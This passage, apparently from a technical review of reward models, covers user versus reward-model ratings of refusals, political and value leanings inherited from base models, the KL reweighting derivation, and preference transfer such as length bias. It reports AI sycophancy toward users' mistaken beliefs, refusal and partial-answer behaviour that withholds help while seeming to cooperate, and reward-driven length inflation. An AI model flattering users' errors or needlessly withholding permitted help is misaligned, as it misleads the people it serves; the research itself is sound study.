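In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly compared users with reward models. They recruited 480 people, who gave 3,840 ratings of replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. They told each participant which motive to imagine. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggests something safer, a partial answer and a full answer. The partial answer gives general information, leaves out anything the user could act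 on, and includes no explicit refusal.

Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they imagined. Of the other four kinds of response, the partial answer did best and the bare refusal worst. The partial answer lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as the bare refusal did.

The researchers then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of reply. The models often ranked the partial answer lowest. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several ranked the bare refusal first, and most of the reward models shifted from favouring full and partial answers to favouring refusals on requests that looked innocent. This suggests that the reward models don't simply reward refusal phrases wherever they appear, as OpenAI's first reward model nearly did. They also disagreed with each other, and on a second set of requests that looked harmful,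 two of the five ranked the full answer first whatever the motive.

The gap between users and reward models may not be a fault in the reward models. Someone who wants to hurt his ex-wife will be happiest with a reply that gives him her address, and participants who imagined malicious motives did react more positively when the chatbot complied. The human-judge standard works badly here because the reply also affects people other than the user. The partial answer also works by seeming to cooperate while withholding information, and a user who noticed might feel deceived.

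Judges that write out a verdict seem closer to the users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of replies to harmful requests on which annotators had disagreed. Language-model judges tended to favour replies that complied over replies that refused. When both replies refused, the judges favoured the one that offered help over the one that only declined. Zhang and colleagues treat refusals with judgmental language as a separate category, which they define almost as OpenAI does, but their comparison of refusals mainly concerns offers of help.

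The evidence that people dislike lectures therefore comes mostly from studies of refusals. Users may vote against a refusal simply because it withholds what they asked for, and none of these studies varied whether the reply judged the user while keeping the amount of help the same. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a refusal with reasons could have been a neutral statement about privacy law or a reproach. Participants rated these refusals somewhat higher than refusals without reasons, particularly for transparency, so people evidently don't object to hearing a reason.

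Both views could also be right about different data. Paid annotators told to reward harmlessness may accept moral criticism of a stranger's offensive request, while LMArena visitors may object to it because they wrote the request themselves and are the ones being criticized.

### A test that varies only the tone

There seems to be no published test of whether a reward model favours moralizing when the reply's content stays fixed. The closest recent work may be *RAW* (2026), which presents a causal method for measuring aversion to refusals in deployed language models, but refusing is a different behaviour from moralizing.

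Such a test would be inexpensive. For each request, a researcher would write one reply that helps and one that declines, then make versions of both that add a single sentence: an apology, a warning, a judgment of the user or a neutral remark of the same length. The effect of moralizing is the score with the judgment minus the score with the neutral remark.

The prompts should include dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and contested moral questions like the daughter's. A reward model that favors moral language in general would score the judgmental version higher even on harmless requests. If the model had learned to favor judgment only in response to cruel requests, it would score that version higher only on those. Lower scores for the judgmental version on all three types of prompt would support the view that annotators' dislike of lectures affects the scores.

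Moralizing sentences added to replies would need careful wording when the question is itself a moral one. Suppose a daughter asks whether to lie to her dying father, and the reply leaves the matter open. Adding "Lying to a dying man is wrong" would change the advice, so the added sentence has to judge her instead, such as "It's troubling that you would even ask." Human judges should rate the same versions, because some requests may deserve a reproach. For example, many people would want a chatbot to tell a man who threatens his ex-wife that he is in the wrong.

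Best-of-n selection would then give a first indication of whether the preference affects the replies users see. The researcher could sample 16 replies to each prompt, select the one the reward model scores highest, and compare how often the selected replies and randomly picked ones judge the user.

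## Political and moral leanings, and where they come from

A reward model can also have a value leaning, such as a tendency to score one side of a political argument higher. Researchers have found such leanings in many open reward models but disagree about the cause. Some attribute these leanings to what developers train for, and others to the base model the reward model starts from.

### Matched political statements

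In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. A pair about taxes might contain "The rich should pay a higher rate" and "Everyone should pay the same rate".

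They first scored the statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was greatest in the largest model, but the models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

Human preferences could easily contain political opinions, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that models tend to answer falsely, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model still gave the left-leaning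 statements higher average scores. The lean usually grew with model size here too, and this comparison is fairer because the data and method stayed the same.

The lean may come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalize the word and appear to have a political opinion. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the 4,000 machine-written facts, so style may explain that case. It did not show a similar lean when trained on the other three datasets, and the researchers leave the cause open.

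The lean also depends on the topic. Each published topic coefficient has to be added to a baseline lean to get the lean on that topic. The table gives these sums for six of the topics. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scores higher. The two columns come from different sets of models, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
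|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation is the only topic in the full analysis on which the models trained on preferences score right-leaning statements higher than left-leaning ones, and judging by the published standard errors, that margin is too small to distinguish from zero. The models trained on facts lean clearly to the right on the death penalty.

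These reward models are old by now. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on reward models from 2026.

### Comparing reward models with public opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined which people reward models resemble, something a left-right score doesn't show. It compared seven open reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States.

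The reward model scores every answer option, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{e^{\text{score of option}}}{\sum_{\text{all options}} e^{\text{score}}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores "a lot" at 2, "some" at 1 and "none" at 0, which converts to shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a group of respondents splits 30%, 40% and 30%. Elle measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the other. Here that distance is 0.58. Dividing it by the largest possible distance, 2, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

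The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model, but the groups ranked in a similar order across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People earning less than $30,000 were among the best matched, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst. Elle argues that reward models with independent preferences would match all groups about equally well, so the shared order must reflect a shared social bias.

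That inference is premature, because a reward model that gave every option the same score would still match some groups better than others, even though its scores would reflect no opinion. In the three-option example, its alignment would be 0.97 with the group that splits 30/40/30 and 0.63 with a group that splits 80/15/5. People with strong political views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, so part of the shared order could come from reward models that give the options nearly equal scores. Repeating the calculation with random scores would show how much.

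Elle's results also don't easily fit a simple left lean. The seven models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, although at least two of them, UltraRM and a DeBERTa model, appear to be the same ones that Fulay and colleagues found leaning left. The survey questions cover science and personal relationships as well as politics, which may explain the difference.

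Elle then tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by adding text to the prompt. One version described a member of the group in the first person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third gave a survey question about the trait and its answer. The effects were statistically significant but very small, with effect sizes from 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without steering.

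Chatbots seem to respond much more to who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all of them leaned left on three political tests. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and across the six models rightward shifts outweighed leftward ones by a factor of eight. The paper interprets this as accommodation to an audience rather than a fixed political disposition. Some of the asymmetry may arise because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right.

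This evidence is about policies. To test whether reward models encourage the same behavior, a researcher could put a self-description in the user's message and score matched political statements as replies. If a conservative self-description raised the scores of right-leaning replies, training against that reward model could teach a policy to tell people what they already believe.

### Does alignment itself lean left?

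*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that calling this a bias is a mistake.

On harmlessness, Hagendorff argues that the norms behind what developers penalize, such as hate speech, harassment and exclusion, overlap with progressive ethics. Conservatives tend to care about harm and fairness too, but also about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines don't mention. On honesty, Hagendorff argues that a truthful model will side with the best available evidence, and that people on the far right more often reject expert views on climate change and vaccines. A model that gave both sides equal weight would look neutral but be less honest. Hagendorff therefore sees researchers who want to remove the left lean as arguing against alignment itself.

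Hagendorff's paper seems to have drawn no published reply, but several findings make its conclusion look too strong. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that training for truth produces a left lean, and suggests that agreement with scientific consensus is the likely reason. If so, the reward models trained on facts should lean left most strongly on climate change. But their left lean was about three and a half times as large on labor unions as on climate change, and science can't settle whether unions are good. On the death penalty, they leaned right. Hagendorff mentions that language models' views vary by topic, but doesn't explain how a lean that follows from honesty could reverse.

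The argument about harmlessness is stronger, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the lean depends on the guidelines developers use now. If models lean left because those guidelines omit loyalty and authority, developers could add them, and Hagendorff describes what a "right-wing alignment" might emphasize. Such a lean would still matter, because annotators who followed the current guidelines carefully could produce a politically tilted reward model without making any mistakes.

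It also seems fairly easy to make a chatbot more neutral. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive popular chatbots as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hagendorff would presumably ask what was lost in making them neutral. Giving both sides equal weight misleads the user about whether vaccines work, but a chatbot can do it on how heavily to tax inheritance without saying anything false. Much of the dispute depends on how many political questions are like the one about inheritance.

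### Political content in the training data

Hagendorff also claims that models acquire the lean during post-training, which includes learning from preferences, rather than simply absorbing it from internet text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence against this claim in three open models with public training data. They had two language models classify samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

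| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Instruction tuning of OLMo 3 | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 4.46 |

Most documents were neutral. Political documents made up about 5% of the pretraining samples and 2.5% of the post-training samples, but those in the post-training samples leaned more heavily to one side.

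Ceron and colleagues then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements about policy, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. They grouped the statements into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared the models' positions with those in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was above 0.9 in the base model, before any instruction tuning or preference training. The later stages strengthened its positions on most issues without changing their direction.

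Each of these correlations is based on only eight issues, and base models answer such questions less consistently than finished chatbots do. Ceron and colleagues also say that they haven't shown causation. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning, so the findings on base models conflict. Still, the lean in OLMo 3 probably didn't come only from post-training.

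The ratio for the preference data is harder to interpret than the others, because a pair in which both replies lean left doesn't train a reward model to favor either side, however many such pairs there are. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared the chosen and rejected replies in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They found that the chosen and rejected replies expressed nearly the same stances on contested topics, and that most pairs differed in style, such as verbosity and tone.

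Ordinary preference data may contain little information about values. The reward model will still score one value above another when a reply has to choose between them. If the training pairs don't determine which value scores higher, what the base model had already learned could. This would also help explain how a reward model trained on science questions could come to favor one side on labor unions.

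### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for inherited values directly, using the same ten reward models as in their exhaustive token searches. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. This time, the models scored words from two lists, compiled and validated by psychologists, as answers to the 54 variants of the "best thing" and "worst thing" questions.

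One word list, the Big Two, contains words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, and communion, meaning relationships with other people. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words relatively higher as the best thing, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words relatively higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. This rules out a general preference for certain words, because a model that favored "freedom" regardless of the question would have ranked it higher as the worst thing too.

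The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If both groups followed bell curves, then at a d of 0.4 a random value from the higher group would exceed a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

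Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. These figures therefore don't show that Llama-based reward models value freedom more than love.

The other list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Psychologists associate care and fairness especially with liberals, and the other three more with conservatives, so neither family is simply further to the left. The difference is evidence that a reward model's values don't come from the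 aims of alignment alone, because developers trained both families for much the same purpose.

However, the evidence on moral foundations is weaker than that on agency and communion. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference in care reversed as expected. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, as if the models favored the words themselves, and the difference in fairness was not significant. The ten models are also not fully independent, since two of the four Gemma-based ones are versions of the same Skywork model.

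### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they start from should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the Big Two list as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning or preference training.

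They then compared the two language models in a way that doesn't depend on a word list. An earlier section gave the formula for the policy that results from training a base model on a reward with a KL penalty. The same formula works backwards. Given any two language models π₁ and π₂, it yields the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

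This is an implicit reward. The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the replies rank. Christian and colleagues print β where the algebra gives 1/β, but this changes only the scale. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the highest-scoring words are the ones a trainer would have to reward most to make Gemma answer like Llama.

In practice, the raw formula puts junk at the top. Suppose Gemma gives some fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. Neither model would ever say it, but the ratio is enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities and call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

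$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where p is the word's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. The table works through three cases with invented probabilities.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| Code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

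By the raw log-ratio, the code fragment would come first by a wide margin. The weighting brings it almost to zero.

To check that the measure, MWLR, finds real differences in values, Christian and colleagues deliberately created one. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and compared it with the original. MWLR ranked all ten words at the top. Several other measures performed equally well when the prompt format matched the one used in training, and one other measure matched MWLR when the format differed. The researchers chose MWLR partly because swapping the two models simply reverses the ranking.

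For the question about the greatest thing ever, the measure ranked 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. "Freedom" came first, with a score of 0.50, and "love" came second to last, at −0.39, just above the asterisks that produce bold type. The positions of these two words are striking because nothing in the method favored words about values. The rest of the list is less clear-cut, with "friend", for instance, sixth on the Llama side.

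The result held in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. The growth may reflect larger models' greater certainty about their favorite answers rather than stronger values. With Llama 3.2 3B kept fixed, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 against the smallest Gemma model to 1.29 against the largest, which can only happen if the largest Gemma gives "Freedom" a lower probability than the smallest does. A model that is more certain of its favorite answer would give every alternative a lower probability.

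### How much preference data it takes

Reward models released by different developers vary in many ways besides the base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. They scored the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

On the 77,000 preference pairs of the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant. As the models moved toward each other, the Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

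The plateau shows that repeating old pairs didn't close the gap, but it gives little evidence about whether training on new ones would. Each step used 16 pairs, so by the fourth checkpoint the models had seen about 64,000 of the 77,000 pairs. Nearly all the remaining training was a second pass through the same data.

Christian and colleagues trained further reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with more data, and the source of the data made little difference. They conclude that roughly 100,000 pairs or more appear necessary to mitigate the gap. They add that this covers only two dimensions of value, and that correcting many at once might take more data.

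A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. On the Skywork data, its distance from the others didn't shrink during training and may have grown, and the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models was still there at 106,000 pairs. The figure of 100,000 therefore applies to only one pair of base models.

The other exception is a pair of reward models that a different team trained on about 632,000 preference pairs, followed by the Skywork data. One starts from Gemma and the other from Llama, and they still differed strikingly on agency and communion after this training. The training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also preserve the base model's values, but they haven't tested this.

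Something similar could apply to their own experiments, which used low-rank adaptation, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Retraining every weight on the same data might or might not erase more of the base model's leaning. Their reward models also had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown how many pairs a much larger model would need.

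### From inherited scores to trained policies

Christian and colleagues write that these biases appear in the behavior of language models trained with the rewards. They inferred this from which words score highest, reasoning that training would push a language model toward those words. They did not train a language model with any of their reward models.

The inference is reasonable, but as with the earlier token searches, a preference between single words may not carry over to whole replies.

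Two studies that did follow policies through training partly support this. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how language models weigh competing aims. They found large shifts in this weighting early in post-training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or the training method. This agrees with the results on reward models, but it doesn't separate what a policy inherits from its own base model from what it learns from a reward model.

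Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 contested questions. Instruction tuning had the largest effect. In one Llama model, training on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points. They then trained policies with PPO against reward models built from ordinary preference data. In their tabulated results, supportive replies rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. They describe such changes as minimal, but the 20-point rise seems a little large for that description.

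They also built a preference dataset in which the chosen reply always supported a position and the rejected reply always opposed it, or the reverse. Even then, PPO changed the share of supportive replies about immigration by no more than 2 points in the Llama model they highlight. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. A reward model's value leaning may therefore have little effect on a policy that the penalty holds close to its starting point. The policy would then keep the values it had before reinforcement learning, including any from its own base model.

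## How a policy absorbs its reward model's preferences

Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the KL penalty largely determines how far a reward model's preferences can move a policy. Earlier sections used the formula for the trade-off between reward and this penalty without deriving it. The derivation is short and shows how a mild preference in the scores can become something the policy does almost every time.

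### Deriving the reweighting formula

Take one prompt x, and suppose a developer could directly set the policy's probability for every possible reply y. The developer wants the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the policy and π_base is the model it started as. A larger β means a weaker penalty, and therefore more optimisation. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's replies, so the two terms combine into one:

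$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Each reply's score is its reward minus a penalty for how much more likely the policy has made it. Doubling a reply's probability adds 0.69/β points to the penalty, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Quadrupling it adds twice as much.

At the best policy, the reward minus the charge is the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the total. Setting the bracketed expression equal to a constant and solving for π gives

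$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by e to the power of β times its reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that no other policy does better. They rewrite the quantity being maximised as

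$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second subtracts something unless π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

When there are only two kinds of reply, training multiplies the odds of the first kind against the second by e to the power of β times the difference in their rewards.

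Suppose the policy hedges in 30% of its replies to the dying father's daughter, and every hedged reply scores 1 point more than every plain one. The odds of a hedged reply start at 3 to 7. At β = 1, training multiplies them by 2.72, and the share of hedged replies rises to about 54%. At β = 5, it multiplies them by 148, and the share reaches 98.5%. The table also shows the results for a policy that starts with only 1% hedged replies.

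| Method | Hedged share, starting at 30% | Hedged share, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 76% | 6.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 98.5% | 60% |
| Best-of-n, n = 4 | 76% | 3.9% |
| Best-of-n, n = 16 | 99.7% | 15% |

The best-of-n rows extend the earlier calculation for four samples. With 16 samples, the chance that all of them are plain is 0.7^16, or about 0.3%.

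Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 1. But the table's figures apply only if hedged replies always outscore plain ones. If they did so in only 73% of mixed pairs, best-of-2 would raise the hedged share from 30% to 40%, rather than to 51%.

A reward gap of 1 point corresponds to a 73% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. A policy that initially hedged in 50% of its replies would hedge in 73% of them at β = 1 and in 99.3% at β = 5. If the 73% reflects a real division of opinion, the 27% of people who prefer a plain answer would almost never get one at β = 5.

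Values of β above 5 are common. Developers usually report the penalty's coefficient, which corresponds to 1/β. The coefficients in the PPO experiments below run from 0.04 to 0.2, so β runs from 25 down to 5, though the effect also depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. At such values, policies probably change less than the formula predicts, because training stops after a limited number of updates.

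### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula covers every possible reply, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 tries and the reward model favours it by 1 point, the formula predicts that it will make up 69% of replies at β = 10. A training run that samples only a few replies to each prompt will probably never sample that kind of answer.

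The formula applies to whole replies, so a policy can also pick up a habit that the reward model has no preference for. Suppose 30% of replies are hedged before training, and 60% of hedged replies are long, compared with 20% of plain ones. If the reward model gives long replies 2 extra points and hedging none, training at β = 1 still raises the hedged share to 48%. A researcher who looked only at the trained policy might wrongly conclude that the reward model favoured hedging.

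Where the reward model scores two kinds of answer equally, the policy keeps the starting model's value leanings. For example, if the starting model recommends honesty three times as often as comfort and both kinds of advice score equally, the ratio stays three to one at any β. The differences between base models that Christian and colleagues (2026) found can enter through either the reward model or the policy, since developers build both from a base model.

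Average scores can mislead too. Suppose every hedged reply scores 1, while 99 in 100 plain replies score 0 and the other, an unusually wise answer, scores 5. Hedged replies then average 1 and plain replies 0.05. Starting from 30%, the hedged share rises to 39% at β = 0.5, but it is only 32% at β = 1 and 1.4% at β = 2, because the exponential gives the rare excellent replies enormous weight. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Audits that compare average scores therefore predict the effects of light optimisation better than those of heavy optimisation.

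Developers often combine several rewards, which add in the exponent, so a preference in one reward model may have no visible effect if another reward cancels it.

### Length in the scores and in the replies

To show that a preference transfers, a study has to measure it in the reward model's scores and in the policy's replies before and after training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this early for length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), training 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human judgements, Stack has technical questions with votes from a website's users, and RLCD has conversations with better and worse replies that a language model was prompted to write.

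| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped replies by length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so PPO had raised the reward almost entirely by producing longer replies. The Stack replies were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

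They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored replies only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policy's replies to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model. The simulated judges may also have a length bias.

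Longer replies can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length rule averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%, so training on length must have changed something else about the replies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive replies to make them longer. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

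Tripling the penalty coefficient cut the average WebGPT reply from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula would suggest, but the RLCD replies stayed about as long as before. The penalty therefore isn't a dependable way to stop a policy from absorbing one particular preference.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between reward and length in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a length bias after PPO. That reward model is from 2023, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer ones penalize padded solutions, so training against a current reward model could make replies shorter on some tasks.

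### Agreement with the user

The evidence on sycophancy is more closely related to moral advice. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Other early studies found more sycophancy after preference training. Shapira and colleagues note that most of this work is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

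In one test, researchers added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

The next experiment applied best-of-n sampling to a policy's own replies. As n increased, the share of sycophantic replies rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on questions where it favoured correction. This is some of the clearest published evidence linking a measured preference in a reward model to a change in the replies users would see.

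Part of the result was inevitable, because best-of-n selects whichever reply the reward model scores highest. But the preference was measured on agreeing and correcting replies from a different model, which had been told which side to take. The experiment therefore shows that scores on scripted replies can predict how best-of-n selects among unscripted ones. This is encouraging for audits that rely on scripted pairs.

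Shapira and colleagues also report that a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from. The formula allows this even though the reward models favoured correction on most questions, because the size of the change varies between questions. A policy hardly changes on questions where it already gives the right answer almost every time, but it can change a lot where its answers are less consistent. Without question-by-question measurements, it isn't clear whether this explains the PPO result.

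They suggest that annotators may favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistake, and predict that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the bias would especially affect data from chatbot comparison websites, where visitors judge answers to their own questions.

These questions all have correct answers, unlike the daughter's, but a researcher could still test for sycophancy by writing two versions of her message. In one, she says she is inclined to tell her father he is forgiven, and in the other, to tell him the truth. A reward model that scored the agreeing reply higher both times would be favouring agreement itself, whichever choice is right. The researcher could then use best-of-n to check whether the policy's advice followed her stated inclination more closely as n increased.

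### Honesty and kindness during training

Murthy and colleagues studied a milder version of the daughter's problem. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker, who privately gives it between one and five stars, has to say how it tasted. The options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers assume that the speaker weighs three aims:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}$$

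The three terms are the value of conveying the true opinion, the value of making the baker feel good, and the value of coming across as someone who strikes a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The researchers can estimate the weight of each term from a language model's choices across many such scenes.

They trained policies from two starting models, Qwen and Llama, on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO, and estimated the weights at regular points during training. The large early shifts mentioned in the previous section came in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information than training on HH-RLHF, which led to more weight on the baker's feelings. These differences are what one would expect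 from the datasets, but neither dataset made the Qwen and Llama policies converge.

This fits the formula, in which the starting model's probabilities always remain as a factor. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the PPO runs used the same one, ArmoRM, for every dataset. Any difference between datasets in those runs must therefore come from something else, such as the supervised fine-tuning on each dataset's chosen replies before PPO. The difference in concern for feelings was clearer under DPO, which learns directly from the preference pairs.

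The study also didn't estimate ArmoRM's own weights. That would be fairly easy, because there are only eight possible things to say about the cake. ArmoRM could score each of them at every star rating, and the same equation would give its balance between honesty and kindness. If PPO moved both policies towards that balance, the experiment would show policies absorbing a value trade-off from their reward model.

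### Emotional tone in summaries

Preference training may also make writing less emotional. For *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then used an automatic classifier to rate how positive or negative the summaries were. If preference training makes summaries more neutral, these ratings should vary less. In the table, as in the paper, a higher coefficient keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

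| Training | Penalty coefficient | Variance of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

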